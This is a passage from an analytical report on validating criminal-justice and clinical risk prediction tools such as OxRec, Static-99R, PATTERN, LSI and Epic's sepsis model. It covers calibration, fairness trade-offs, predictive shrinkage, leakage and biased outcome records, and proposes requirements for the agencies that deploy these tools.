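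The correction lowered the predicted risks but could not restore the lost discrimination. Some of the loss may come from the data, which used "drinking a lot", for example, in place of a diagnosis of alcohol use disorder. The old boundaries between low, medium and high risk were also no longer useful after the correction, so the researchers set new ones at 10% and 30%. At 10%, the tool flagged 68% of the prisoners who did not reoffend violently, and at 30% it flagged 6%. Anyone who recalibrates a tool therefore has to reconsider its thresholds. The Dutch probation service adopted OxRec, and government inspectors later examined its use of the tool.

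In England the error was in the opposite direction, with predicted probabilities that were too low. *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England* (Beaudry, Yu and colleagues, 2023) followed 1,770 people released into the Thames Valley police area. The AUC was 0.71, but 43% reoffended violently within two years, about double the Swedish rate. The English figure counts people whom the police suspected of a violent offence, while the Swedish one counts only convictions. Official reoffending rates in the two countries are similar, so the different definitions probably explain much of the gap.

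Beaudry and colleagues raised the baseline and multiplied every weight by 0.67 for the one-year risk and 0.54 for the two-year risk. In the Swedish formula, being male doubled the rate of violent reoffending. After the two-year correction it raises the rate by only about 45%. The published formulas make it possible to compare this correction with one for the base rate alone:

| Two-year risk, Swedish formula | After correcting only the base rate (21% to 43%) | English version |
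|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 30% |
| 10% | 24% | 40% |
| 20% | 42% | 54% |
| 40% | 65% | 70% |

Correcting only the base rate would have brought predicted risks close to the right level for people at high risk but left them far too low for everyone else. Someone with a Swedish risk of 5% would have moved to 13%, less than half the 30% in the English version. The predictors separated people less sharply in England, perhaps because the researchers used police warnings in place of psychiatric diagnoses and had no data on education or income. Beaudry and colleagues also point to differences between the two groups. For example, 63% of the English group had been employed before prison, compared with 25% of the Swedish group.

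They concluded that the predictors had similar effects in both countries and that the model did not need refitting, but a multiplier of 0.54 casts some doubt on that conclusion. Even after the update, the tool slightly overstated risk for people with low scores and understated it for people with high scores. They also describe the original error inconsistently, giving an observed-to-expected ratio of about 1.7 but saying that the actual risk was two to three times the prediction. The second description fits their formulas better.

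Members of the team that developed OxRec took part in both studies, and both studies tested the updated formula on the same people used to update it. Testing it on the next group of released prisoners would be stricter. The English probabilities also include police suspicion, so a judge who read a 54% risk as the chance of a violent conviction would overestimate that chance.

### Static-99R and the problem with national norms

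Static-99R, the ten-item form for predicting sexual reoffending, comes with norms, tables of the expected reoffending rate at each score. An evaluator adds up a man's points and looks up the rate. This works only if men with the same score reoffend at about the same rate everywhere.

In 2012 the Canadian psychologist Maaike Helmus and colleagues compared the samples behind the norms for a form used to assess men's risk of reoffending. The form ranked men fairly consistently across samples, but the reoffending rate at a given score varied considerably. An evaluator who quotes a single rate for a score is therefore assuming that the man resembles a particular sample.

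Palo Alto University's *But does it actually work?* summarises a later study of routine use, in which Helmus and colleagues (2021) examined 4,433 men whom probation officers in British Columbia had assessed with Static-99R or a companion form. Static-99R distinguished reoffenders from the others moderately well, but fewer men reoffended than the norms predicted, so an officer who relied on the norms would have overestimated the risk.

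The same researchers pooled 15 field studies of Static-99R and judged that the results supported its continued use. The results varied a good deal, and one study, of men Texas was screening for detention after their sentences, found an AUC of only 0.57. The pooled average is evidence that Static-99R can rank people, but it gives a new jurisdiction little help with probabilities, because in British Columbia the ranking was acceptable and the predicted rates were inaccurate. A deployer that wants to quote a percentage needs outcome data from its own population.

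### PATTERN and yearly revalidation by law

The First Step Act of 2018 requires the US Department of Justice to review and validate PATTERN, the federal prison system's risk assessment tool, every year and publish the results. PATTERN's ratings affect how long people stay in prison. For every 30 days in which they take part in approved programmes, eligible prisoners earn ten days of credit, plus five more if they keep a minimum or low rating.

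The tool has four points formulas, for general and violent reoffending among men and among women. The August 2024 review covered 40,293 people who left federal prison in the year to September 2019. General reoffending meant any new arrest or return to federal custody within three years. At the last assessment before release, the AUCs for the four formulas ranged from 0.745 to 0.776. The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* gives a range of 0.75 to 0.79 for earlier releases, so discrimination had barely changed.

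Calibration by group was much worse. The review's appendix contains enough detail to work out how often men with each general risk rating reoffended within three years:

| Group | Minimum | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 12% | 32% | 63% | 80% |
| Black men | 7% | 30% | 55% | 76% |
| Hispanic men | 7% | 31% | 58% | 76% |
| Asian men | 3% | 20% | 53% | 80% |
| Native American men | 12% | 56% | 78% | 87% |
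| All men | 10% | 31% | 59% | 77% |

Some cells are small, with only 34 Native American men rated minimum and 75 Asian men rated medium. Even so, the tool appears to work well in the bottom row despite large differences between groups. Among Native American men rated low, 56% reoffended, about the same share as among Black men rated medium. A low rating qualifies a man for the extra credits, but a medium rating does not.

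The reviewers also used regression to test whether race still predicted reoffending after accounting for the PATTERN score. If the score meant the same for everyone, it would not. At equal scores, Black men were 6.6 percentage points less likely to reoffend than white men, and Black women were 7.9 points less likely than white women. The scores overstated the risk for Hispanic men and women by just over 4 points, and understated it by 12.5 points for Native American men and 11.1 points for Native American women.

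For violent reoffending, the result partly reversed. At equal scores on the violence formula, Black men were 4.9 percentage points more likely than white men to have a new arrest for violence. PATTERN therefore overstates the risk for Black men on only one of its two outcomes, a difference that a rule requiring a single fairness figure would miss.

The first yearly review, in January 2021, found errors in how the tool scored and coded its items, and the department rebuilt it as version 1.3. The reviews also repeatedly measured the racial differences, which did not go away. From the group released in 2018 to the group released in 2019, the overstatement for Black women grew from 6.9 to 7.9 points, while the overstatement for Hispanic men shrank from about 6 to just over 4. The Act requires the department to reduce any disparities as far as possible, and the National Institute of Justice calls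 this its leading concern about the tool.

One remedy may reduce accuracy only slightly. In *Fairness Regularized Risk Assessment Models*, a conference presentation, Hester, Ridgeway and Labrecque (2025), who work on the official reviews, refitted the formula to balance accurate prediction against a penalty for differences in calibration between racial groups. Everybody still gets the same formula. They also required that a more serious criminal record never lower a score and that taking part in rehabilitation never raise it. Calibration within groups improved, and the overall AUC fell only from 0.78 to 0.77. These results come from past releases, and the official tool still has to pass the same test on new ones.

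The reviews also fell behind schedule. The Federal Bureau of Prisons' *AG Reports on FSA* lists them in January 2021, December 2021, March 2023 and August 2024, so the last two gaps were 15 and 17 months. *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, still identified the August 2024 review as the latest. The department's separate duty to report to Congress on the Act expired in 2025, and GAO noted in March 2026 that Congress had not renewed it.

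The four reviews produced under the law have so far tested only PATTERN's formula, not the tool as staff use it. Staff began using PATTERN in January 2020, after everybody in the reviews had left prison, so the reviewers calculated from old records what the scores would have been. The next group, released in the year to September 2020, will be the first to include people whom staff had scored before release, but the pandemic and that summer's unrest may have changed both releases and arrests.

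### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

When base rates differ between groups, no imperfect tool can both give ratings that mean the same risk in every group and make mistakes equally often across groups. Many people would expect a fair tool to do both.

Suppose a tool gives only two ratings, and in both groups 60% of people rated high and 10% of people rated low reoffend. It is perfectly calibrated in each group. Group A has a base rate of 40% and group B has a base rate of 20%, with 1,000 people in each:

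| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high | 600, of whom 360 reoffend | 200, of whom 120 reoffend |
| Rated low | 400, of whom 40 reoffend | 800, of whom 80 reoffend |
| People who do not reoffend but are rated high | 240 of 600 (40%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| People who reoffend but are rated low | 40 of 400 (10%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |

A harmless person in group A is four times as likely to get a high rating as a harmless person in group B, even though the tool treats the groups the same. A high rating means a 60% risk and a low rating means a 10% risk. Group A has a base rate of 40%, so the tool has to rate more of its members as high to match that rate, and some of those people will be harmless.

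Changing the thresholds does not solve the problem. If both groups had the same error rates, a high rating would multiply a person's odds of reoffending by the same number in both. The base-rate odds are 0.67 in group A and 0.25 in group B, so the odds after a high rating would also differ. With group A's error rates applied to both groups, a high rating would mean a 60% risk in group A and 36% in group B. The difference disappears only if the base rates are equal or the tool never makes a mistake.

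This conflict was behind a 2016 dispute about COMPAS. ProPublica reported that the tool wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk far more often than white defendants. The tool's defenders replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates in both groups. Both measures were legitimate, but they could not both be equal across the two groups because the groups' base rates differed.

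PATTERN's separate formulas for men and women show the same conflict in real data. The general ratings mean roughly the same for both sexes. Among people rated low, 31% of men and 34% of women reoffended. Among those rated medium, 59% of men and 56% of women did. But overall, 47% of men reoffended, compared with 31% of women. If a medium or high rating counts as a flag, the tool did not flag 30% of the men who reoffended and 64% of the women who reoffended. Among people who did not reoffend, it flagged 29% of the men and 11% of the women.

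Differences in base rates don't fully account for every gap in error rates, however. Among men who did not reoffend, PATTERN flagged 41% of Black men and 19% of white men. The base rates of reoffending were 50% for Black men and 43% for white men. If PATTERN had flagged the same share of Black reoffenders as white ones, and its flags had been correct equally often, the difference in base rates alone would have led it to flag 25% of the Black men who did not reoffend. Some of the remaining 16 points would persist in a calibrated tool, because a group with a higher base rate usually has more people above any threshold. But PATTERN's flags were also correct less often for Black men (66%) than for white men (72%), and developers can reduce that error.

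A rule that requires only "fairness evidence" is weak, because developers can choose which tests to report. A developer can report that a tool is calibrated in each group and omit its unequal error rates, or report equal error rates and omit its miscalibration within groups. Requiring equality on every measure is no better, because when base rates differ between groups, only a perfect tool could comply.

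Calibration by group is the better requirement for a score that people read as a probability. Without it, defendants from different groups can have the same score but different risks, and a judge who relies on the score will treat them alike. But calibration is only a minimum. Hester and colleagues point out that a tool that gave everybody the average rearrest rate would be perfectly fair by their measure but useless for assessing risk. A calibrated tool can also do great harm through false alarms in a group with a high base rate, so the evidence should include error rates too. And a tool can be perfectly calibrated to recorded outcomes that are biased, as arrests may be.

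### What to require

The following requirements are proposals drawn from this evidence. Before using a tool, a deployer should have to show:

- the observed-to-expected ratio, the calibration slope and the calibration curve for its own recent cases, using the outcome, follow-up period and item definitions that apply in practice
- the same three measures for each sex and each main racial or ethnic group, with a plain statement of which groups are too small to test
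- the error rates and the base rate for each group at the threshold in use, as information for the people who approve the tool and not as a test of equality
- the largest calibration error it will accept near that threshold, which it must set before seeing the results
- any recalibration or refitting, with results from people whose data played no part in it.

The fourth item matters because errors far from the threshold may not change how anyone is treated. In PATTERN, the boundary between low and medium determines who earns the extra credits, so the 56% reoffending rate among Native American men rated low should count for more than an error of the same size at the top of the scale.

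Calibration evidence should also expire after a set period, starting when the researchers stop counting outcomes, not when they publish. Two years seems a reasonable limit, though this is a judgement and a fast-changing population may need a shorter one. The August 2024 review of PATTERN used outcomes up to September 2022, so under a two-year limit its evidence would have expired about a month after publication. Any such evidence should expire sooner if the formula, the software, the definition of an item or the kind of people scored changes.

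Long follow-up makes this requirement hard to meet, since three-year outcomes aren't known until at least three years after scoring. Deployers can use one-year outcomes as an early check. The PATTERN reviewers found substantially the same racial differences with one-year and two-year outcomes as with three-year ones.

When the evidence lapses, the deployer should stop using the scores in decisions. It could go back to running the algorithm silently to collect the outcomes it needs for a new validation. The annual reports required by the First Step Act repeatedly showed that PATTERN was miscalibrated by race, but the prison system kept using the scores. With an expiry date, a deployer could continue only if it produced new evidence.

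## Why tools do worse in use than in their own studies

Recalibration can correct a tool's probabilities but not its ranking of people, and many tools rank people less accurately in a new place than in the study that introduced them. Criminologists call this loss of accuracy predictive shrinkage. *Never Going to Let You Down* (Hamilton, Kigerl and colleagues, 2024) traces it in two widely used families of tools. One is the LSI-R and its successor, the LS/CMI, which descend from the LSI, a Canadian questionnaire of the early 1980s. The other is the Ohio Risk Assessment System (ORAS), which several states have adopted under different names.

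| Tool | People tested | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| LSI | Development sample, Canada | 0.77 |
| LSI family | Other Canadian samples, pooled | 0.69 |
| LSI family | US samples, pooled | 0.61 |
| ORAS | Development sample, 678 people on probation in Ohio | 0.70 |
| ORAS | Texas, after changes to the questions | 0.66 |
| ORAS | Indiana | 0.59 |

In American use, the LSI family of tools kept only about two fifths of the advantage over guessing that the original had in its own study. A state that bought the tool because of that study's 0.77 got a much weaker predictor. The loss has several possible causes, which call for different remedies.

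### Noise, small samples and new places

Overfitting is most severe when developers try many items on few people. The LSI's developers piloted 59 items on 112 residents of halfway houses. Statisticians can reduce overfitting by pulling a model's weights towards zero, a technique also called shrinkage. It helps on average, but *Regression shrinkage methods for clinical prediction models do not guarantee improved performance*, a simulation study, warns against relying on it for any particular small dataset.

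The test sample can also be too small. Suppose a tool's true AUC is 0.70. By the standard formula, a study of 100 people, 20 of whom reoffend, would usually produce an AUC between 0.56 and 0.84. With 500 people and 100 reoffenders, the range narrows to between 0.64 and 0.76. Chance can raise or lower the result, so a small sample does not by itself make a tool look better than it is. Results are inflated when developers keep adjusting a tool until it does well, or when disappointing results go unpublished.

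Small tests are normal in forensic psychiatry. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 publications that tested 36 tools on 10,460 patients discharged from secure hospitals in 12 countries. The average study had 209 patients. About 12% of such patients are reconvicted of violence within two years, so a study of that size would record about 25 outcomes, while statistical guidelines recommend at least 100. Across studies of every size, AUCs for violent reoffending ranged from 0.39, which is worse than guessing, to 0.86. The reviewers pooled only independent studies with at least 100 patients, whose AUCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.77. Four tools had enough of these studies to pool, and their pooled AUCs were 0.64 to 0.72.

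A tool developed on a large sample can still predict less well in a new place. Hamilton and colleagues developed a questionnaire called STRONG-R from the records of 56,606 people supervised in Washington State, a sample large enough that overfitting should have been slight. When they applied the Washington weights to 17,689 people in Tennessee, the average AUC across four kinds of reoffending fell from 0.76 to 0.69 for men and from 0.73 to 0.64 for women. The averages rose to 0.75 and 0.74 after the researchers estimated new weights from Tennessee's data and revised some answer categories, so the questions were still informative there.

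This is good evidence that a change of place can lower a tool's AUC by 7 to 9 points without any overfitting. It is weaker evidence for the new version. The researchers tested that version by cross-validation, building the formula on nine tenths of the Tennessee sample, testing it on the remaining tenth, and repeating this for each tenth, so nobody has yet shown how it performs on later cases. They also call it "likely unrivaled by any contemporary tool", although they compared it only with other versions of their own tool, STRONG-R.

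### Who runs the test

Fazel, Burghart and colleagues (2022), in *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*, searched for validation studies of 11 tools that courts commonly use and found 36, covering 597,665 people. The tools' developers co-wrote nine of these studies, which included 70% of the people. The 27 independent studies covered 177,711 people and only seven of the tools. Developers co-wrote every eligible study of ORAS and of OASys, a British tool whose studies covered nearly 290,000 people. Two other tools, including Indiana's version of ORAS, had no eligible studies.

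In the 16 independent studies with more than 500 people, AUCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.75. The LSI-R was tested most often, six times, with a median AUC of 0.65. AUCs were typically higher in smaller studies and in those that the tools' developers co-wrote, and the highest figure for Static-99 came from a smaller study co-written by a developer. A statistical check across all the tools found no clear sign of publication bias, so missing studies may not explain these higher AUCs.

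Developers may get better results without cheating. They may train scorers better than an ordinary agency does, or apply their own manual more faithfully. They may also choose the most flattering of several defensible analyses without noticing. A deployer needs an independent estimate of the tool's predictive validity in all of these cases, because it will not have the developer's staff or enthusiasm.

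The reviewers have an interest too, because Fazel belongs to the team that developed OxRec. The reviewers praise OxRec as a better-quality tool, citing an AUC of 0.76. That figure came from the team's own Swedish study, which the review's rule on authorship would have excluded from its main analysis. Among Dutch prisoners, OxRec's AUC was 0.68.

The reviews also show that a typical validation study leaves out much of what a deployer needs to know. Only two of the 36 sentencing studies reported calibration, both for Static-99, and in one of them the tool predicted 90% more reoffenders than there were. Most did not report false positives or false negatives. In forensic psychiatry, 41 of the 50 studies reported only the AUC, and one reported calibration. The reviewers rated 14 of the 16 larger independent sentencing studies, and 49 of the 50 psychiatric ones, at high risk of bias. They used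 a checklist designed for medical models and concede that it may be too strict for research on crime, so these ratings don't help much in distinguishing better studies from worse ones. The missing calibration and error rates are a stronger criticism of the studies than the bias ratings.

### Scoring by busy staff

The LSI-R and similar forms depend on the scorer's judgement. In a research project, a few trained people may score every case with plenty of time, whereas probation officers in an agency score between other duties, and two officers may give the same person different totals. Researchers measure agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when scorers agree perfectly and near 0 when their scores have nothing in common. Fazel and colleagues found values mostly between 0.70 and 0.90, with a low of 0.68 for the LS/CMI. They found only one relevant estimate each for COMPAS,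 the LS/CMI and the HCR-20 (a guide clinicians use to judge the risk of violence), and none for OASys.

Researchers disagree about how much of the loss comes from poor scoring. According to Hamilton and colleagues, a 2014 analysis of the LSI family attributed the weak American results to worse training, less reliable scoring and scattered criminal records. Hamilton and colleagues themselves blame differences between jurisdictions.

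A rough calculation supports Hamilton and colleagues on the scoring. It assumes that scores follow a bell curve among both reoffenders and others, and that scoring errors are random. If agreement falls from 0.9 to 0.7, an AUC of 0.77 drops only to about 0.74. For the AUC to drop to 0.61, agreement would have to fall to about 0.13, which is close to filling in the form at random. Tennessee's experience also supports them. The Washington weights did badly there even though software filled in criminal histories automatically and assessors had to stay accurate to keep their jobs.

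Errors that lean in one direction are more worrying, because they can decide an individual case while barely changing the AUC. The best-studied example is the PCL-R, a 20-item psychopathy checklist that clinicians score from interviews and files. Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and their colleagues compared the scores that opposing experts gave the same men in Texas hearings on whether to detain sex offenders after their sentences end. The scores tended to favour the side that had hired the expert.

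Lawyers might pick experts who already lean their way. To test this, the same group paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score identical case files in an experiment published in 2013. Those who believed the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher scores than those who believed the defence had. The effect was larger on the PCL-R than on Static-99R, which leaves less room for judgement.

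This problem has no simple fix. Oberlader and Verschuere tested a proposed safeguard that controls the order in which assessors see case information, and concluded that it did not protect them from biasing context. Critics replied that the study made the method look less effective than it is. Another option is to have a computer fill in the form from existing records. The Bureau of Justice Assistance says this helps ensure that everybody is assessed consistently. It removes disagreement between scorers, but not mistakes in the records or the software.

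### Leakage and the hospital sepsis model

Leakage occurs when a test uses information that nobody would have when making the decision. A researcher who scores old probation files, for instance, might read a note about "renewed offending" that an officer added after the arrest the tool is supposed to predict. The tool then looks more accurate in the study than it would be in use.

The best-documented example is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals installed it. It regularly gives each patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), University of Michigan researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63, substantially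 worse than Epic had reported. It missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*).

Epic disputed the study. Part of the gap between the two sets of results came from how each side defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which are a poor guide to when a patient fell ill. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so a score that rises afterwards tells the doctor little, even though it counts as a successful prediction in a test on old records.

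Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) gives Epic's own AUCs for it as 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites, based on a video call with two Epic employees. The researchers tested the model on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, each of which had adjusted it first. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. The new version's AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors had shown they suspected sepsis by ordering antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test.

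*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect at a Boston hospital group. The second version of the model, trained on local records, ran silently on 198,494 hospital visits. Its AUC was 0.89, but only 0.75 for scores computed before the first lactate order. Cutting off the scores at the first order for antibiotics or blood cultures made no difference. Leakage may not explain the whole drop at the lactate cutoff, because a measure of how often alerts were right improved there, which suggests that the mix of patients had also changed.

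Leakage can also come from the analysis itself. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so researchers must choose which of a patient's scores to test. A common method takes the highest score in the hours before sepsis began for patients who developed it, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. Clinicians can't do this at the bedside, because it requires knowing who will develop sepsis and when. The method also ignores earlier false alarms in patients who later developed sepsis.

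In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) applied this method to 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. They used the second version without local adjustment and got an AUC of 0.86. When they instead checked, hour by hour, whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the average AUC was 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one, compared with six by the first method. When they silenced alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do to spare their staff, the AUC fell to 0.53.

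Two other teams got better results when they tested every score, including an AUC of 0.84 over eight hours in Dutta and colleagues' study. Both had adjusted the model locally. They also seem to have pooled scores from all hours of the stay, while Tuttle and colleagues calculated the AUC separately for each hour and averaged the results. Most sepsis at the Tufts hospitals began within 12 hours of arrival, when scores also tend to be high, so pooling probably raises the AUC of a model that recognises when a patient has just arrived. The hourly figure is closer to what a nurse has to decide, which is whether a patient needs attention now.

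### A narrower range of people

A tool separates people easily when they are very different. If an agency uses it only on people who are already somewhat alike, its AUC falls even though the tool has not changed.

In the New Mexico results for the PSA, the AUC for a new arrest was 0.68 across all 1,000 defendants. If the police began releasing everyone with a score of 1 or 2 without a hearing, judges would see only the 528 defendants with scores of 3 to 6. The AUC among them would be 0.60, even though their scores and rearrest rates had not changed. A judge who relied on the 0.68 would overestimate how well the tool ranked the defendants in court, because that figure includes easier comparisons with people who scored 1 or 2.

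In the study by Dutta and colleagues, 68% of patients went home from the emergency department, and hardly any of them had sepsis. The AUC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted to hospital, one in ten of whom had sepsis. Tuttle and colleagues also found an AUC of 0.75 among patients over 69, who had sepsis most often. In Wong and colleagues' study, the AUC ranged from 0.82 in a large specialist hospital to 0.92 in a hospital with less sepsis. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes an earlier nine-hospital study of the model's first version, which also suggested that such models may be most useful where patients are less ill.

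The patients or defendants who are hardest to rank are often the ones deployers want help with, so a low AUC in the field does not always mean the tool is bad. Before blaming the formula, an evaluator should check whether the original study included many people whose risk was obvious without the tool.

### Tools that hold up

Some tools keep their ability to rank people by risk once they are in use. The strongest example in criminal justice is the PCRA, which US federal probation officers use for people under supervision. Two independent studies of routine assessments, covering about 90,000 people in total, each found an AUC of about 0.73. One of them was among the only two large sentencing studies that Fazel and colleagues did not rate at high risk of bias. However, the larger study followed people for only six months, and the PCRA's AUC for sexual reoffending was 0.63 in other research.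 PATTERN, the federal prison tool, also kept nearly the same AUC from one yearly review to the next, although those reviews calculated its scores from old records. Both tools are used in the federal system they were made for, so a change of place could not have lowered their AUCs.

The second version of the sepsis model also did well by its developer's own measure, matching Epic's figures at the Tufts hospitals without local adjustment. But a stable AUC does not mean the same threshold will work at every hospital. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14, while MetroHealth in Cleveland could use 35. Epic's suggested starting point of 25 would have missed more than 40% of cases at Michigan and less than 40% at MetroHealth. Across the four sites, 74% to 87% of the patients flagged at 60% sensitivity did not have sepsis.

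The losses in these studies vary widely. Some tools lost almost nothing, the LSI family lost 16 points of AUC in the United States, and the sepsis model's AUC was 24 points lower when Tuttle and colleagues tested it hour by hour. A deployer therefore can't rely on a general discount for shrinkage, and can't tell in advance from the developer's figure how much a tool will lose.

### What to require

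The CSG Justice Center, an American policy organisation, advises agencies to complete a local validation, ideally before they use a tool, and points out that predictive validity is not a property of the instrument itself. The proposal here goes further, on the strength of the evidence above. Local validation should be a condition of use, and somebody other than the developer should carry it out. A deployer would have to present:

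- a test by people with no financial or professional stake in the tool, who wrote down their analysis before they saw the outcomes
- scores that the deployer's own staff or software produced in ordinary work, with nothing in them that became known after the decision
- results for the people whose cases the tool will actually affect, leaving out those whom nobody would have scored
- at least 100 people who had the outcome, or a clear statement that the test was too small and how wide the margin of error is
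- for any form that needs judgement, a sample of cases that two members of staff scored without seeing each other's totals, and in contested hearings a comparison of scores by the side that hired the assessor
- for a tool that scores people repeatedly, the number of false alerts per true one as staff would receive them, including any rule for silencing alerts.

Developers should still supply their own studies, which help a deployer decide whether a tool is worth testing, but those studies should not count as the test. The deployer should fund the test and not let the developer choose the evaluator. Fazel and colleagues observe that government agencies have paid for most of this research and that many agencies commission the tools' developers to do it.

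The main objection to testing a tool locally before use is the time it takes, especially for small agencies. A county that releases 300 people a year, of whom 20% reoffend within a year, would need 20 months of releases to include 100 people who reoffend, and another year to follow up the last people released. The county could use old records to reject a tool sooner, but those records cannot show how its officers will fill in a new form. Neighbouring counties that use the same form could pool their cases for the main test, as long as each one checks its own scorers. The objection is weaker for hospitals, because sepsis appears within days. The Boston group collected data on nearly 200,000 visits in under six months while its staff saw none of the scores.

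## When the outcome data are wrong, missing or changed by the decision

Even an independent test on the deployer's own cases compares scores with recorded outcomes, which can mislead in ways that a larger sample doesn't fix. The records may describe a different event from the one the deployer wants to prevent. They may be blank for everyone the deployer detained or turned away. The deployer's response to a score may also have changed the outcome.

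### An arrest is not an offence

Suppose 30% of people reoffend in each of two groups of 1,000. The police catch half of the reoffenders in group A and 80% of those in group B, perhaps because they patrol group B's neighbourhoods more heavily. The records then show reoffending rates of 15% and 24%. A tool that gives everyone their group's recorded rate is perfectly calibrated to the records in both groups. Its AUC is 0.57 against the records but 0.5 against actual conduct, because its scores reflect only the difference in how often the police catch reoffenders. A court that restricts people with a predicted risk of 20% or more would restrict everybody in group B and nobody in group A.

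The tool can do this without data on anyone's group, since a home address or a count of past arrests carries much of the same information. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* questions the common advice that developers should use all the data they have. In this example, the tool would be better without the address. Everybody would get a risk of 19.5%, which is too low, but people who are equally likely to reoffend would get the same score.

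Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *It's COMPASlicated*, examined the best-known dataset in this field, the Florida court records behind the 2016 dispute over COMPAS. Researchers routinely test new fairness methods on these records as if they showed who had reoffended, but the records show only whom the police arrested again. Restricting the outcome to violent crime does not solve the problem, because research that Bao and colleagues cite found that arrest rates for violent offences also vary with race.

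Missed hearings are a poor proxy for flight too. Flight and violent crime are among the few concerns that American case law accepts as grounds for holding someone before trial, but the data usually count every missed hearing, whatever the reason. In surveys, people say they missed court because of work, scheduling or transport. Somebody who missed court for one of these reasons needs help such as a travel voucher or a text reminder, but a score labelled "flight risk" points the court towards jail.

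The COMPAS data have further faults that affect the published error rates. The two-year follow-up period includes arrests made after the case had closed, when the pretrial release decision no longer mattered. The follow-up also differs in length between people with a new arrest and people without one.

Surveys of victims can show how much the records miss. *Criminal Charges, Risk Assessment, and Violent Recidivism in Cases of Domestic Abuse* (Black, Grogger and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in Minnesota that randomly assigned how the police should respond to domestic violence. Over the next 12 months, police records showed repeat abuse in 13% of the cases assigned to arrest and 26% of the baseline cases. Victim surveys put the rates at 19% and 37%. Police records captured about 70% of the surveyed rate in both groups, so both sources showed that arrest halved repeat abuse. Missing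 offences do much less damage when the records miss the same share in every group.

Most deployers have no such survey. They can still work out how uneven policing would have to be to change their conclusion, which is a form of the sensitivity analysis suggested in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020). In the example, group B's recorded rate is 1.6 times group A's. If the police are 1.6 times as likely to catch group B's offenders, the groups reoffend at the same rate. If they are only 1.2 times as likely, group B's members reoffend a third more often. The range of plausible ratios should come from local evidence where possible. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023), which studies uneven enforcement and risk tools, relies on national estimates and acknowledges that these probably hide large regional differences.

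This kind of analysis can reverse a finding of bias or enlarge it. One state commission observed that its sentencing tool appeared to overestimate the risk of white offenders. If the police there caught white offenders less often than others, the tool may have estimated their reoffending correctly. Judged by the records, the federal prison tool PATTERN overstates Black men's risk by 6.6 percentage points relative to white men's. The true gap is wider if the police arrest Black offenders more readily than white offenders.

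### Naming the outcome before choosing the data

In psychology, a measure has construct validity if it captures the concept it is meant to capture. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston, Holstein and colleagues (2022) turn this idea into questions for an agency to discuss before it builds or uses a tool. The most useful question is what the agency would ask an oracle that could answer anything about the future. The agency then lists its recorded outcomes and describes how each differs from the oracle's answer, and for which people.

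Their example is a child welfare hotline, where staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The oracle question is whether the child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. One recorded outcome is another call about the same child within, say, six months. But people sometimes call when nothing is wrong, and some children suffer without anybody calling. People are also more likely to call about poorer families and families of colour, whatever the true risk. Another possible outcome is that the agency removes the child from home within two years. Removal is closer to serious harm, but it can happen only to families the agency investigates. The agency therefore has to choose between a noisy outcome it can see for every family and a more serious one it can see for only some.

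Developers can check a proxy by testing the score against a second outcome whose errors have different causes. The developers of the screening tool used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, trained it to predict removal from home. They found that the same score also identified children with a higher risk of emergency visits or hospital stays for injuries. This is useful evidence because the agency that removes children doesn't decide which children need treatment for injuries. The evidence would be weaker if the same prejudices affected both records, and Coston and colleagues repeat a warning that a second measure can share the limitations of the first.

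Poor proxies have also caused problems outside the courts. A health-care algorithm that used medical costs as a proxy for medical need underestimated the needs of Black patients. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions wanted to find fraudulent benefit claims but used any inaccuracy in a claim as the outcome, so honest mistakes counted as fraud. A London medical school trained an admissions program on its own past decisions, and the program then screened out women and ethnic minorities. Each of these tools could have had a good AUC when tested against its own records.

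### Testing whether a score predicts something it should not

A score has discriminant validity if it doesn't just measure something correlated with what it is meant to measure. A depression questionnaire, for instance, should do more than identify people with anxiety. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a statistical test of this for risk scores. The analyst names the intended outcome, or the best available proxy, and something the score should not be predicting, such as race. They use part of the data to find the best-fitting conversion of the score into a probability of each. They then measure how far each probability was from the truth for every person in the rest of the data, and test whether the errors are reliably smaller for the intended outcome. A tool that passes probably isn't just predicting the thing it shouldn't, but one that fails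 may be doing so, or the sample may be too small to tell.

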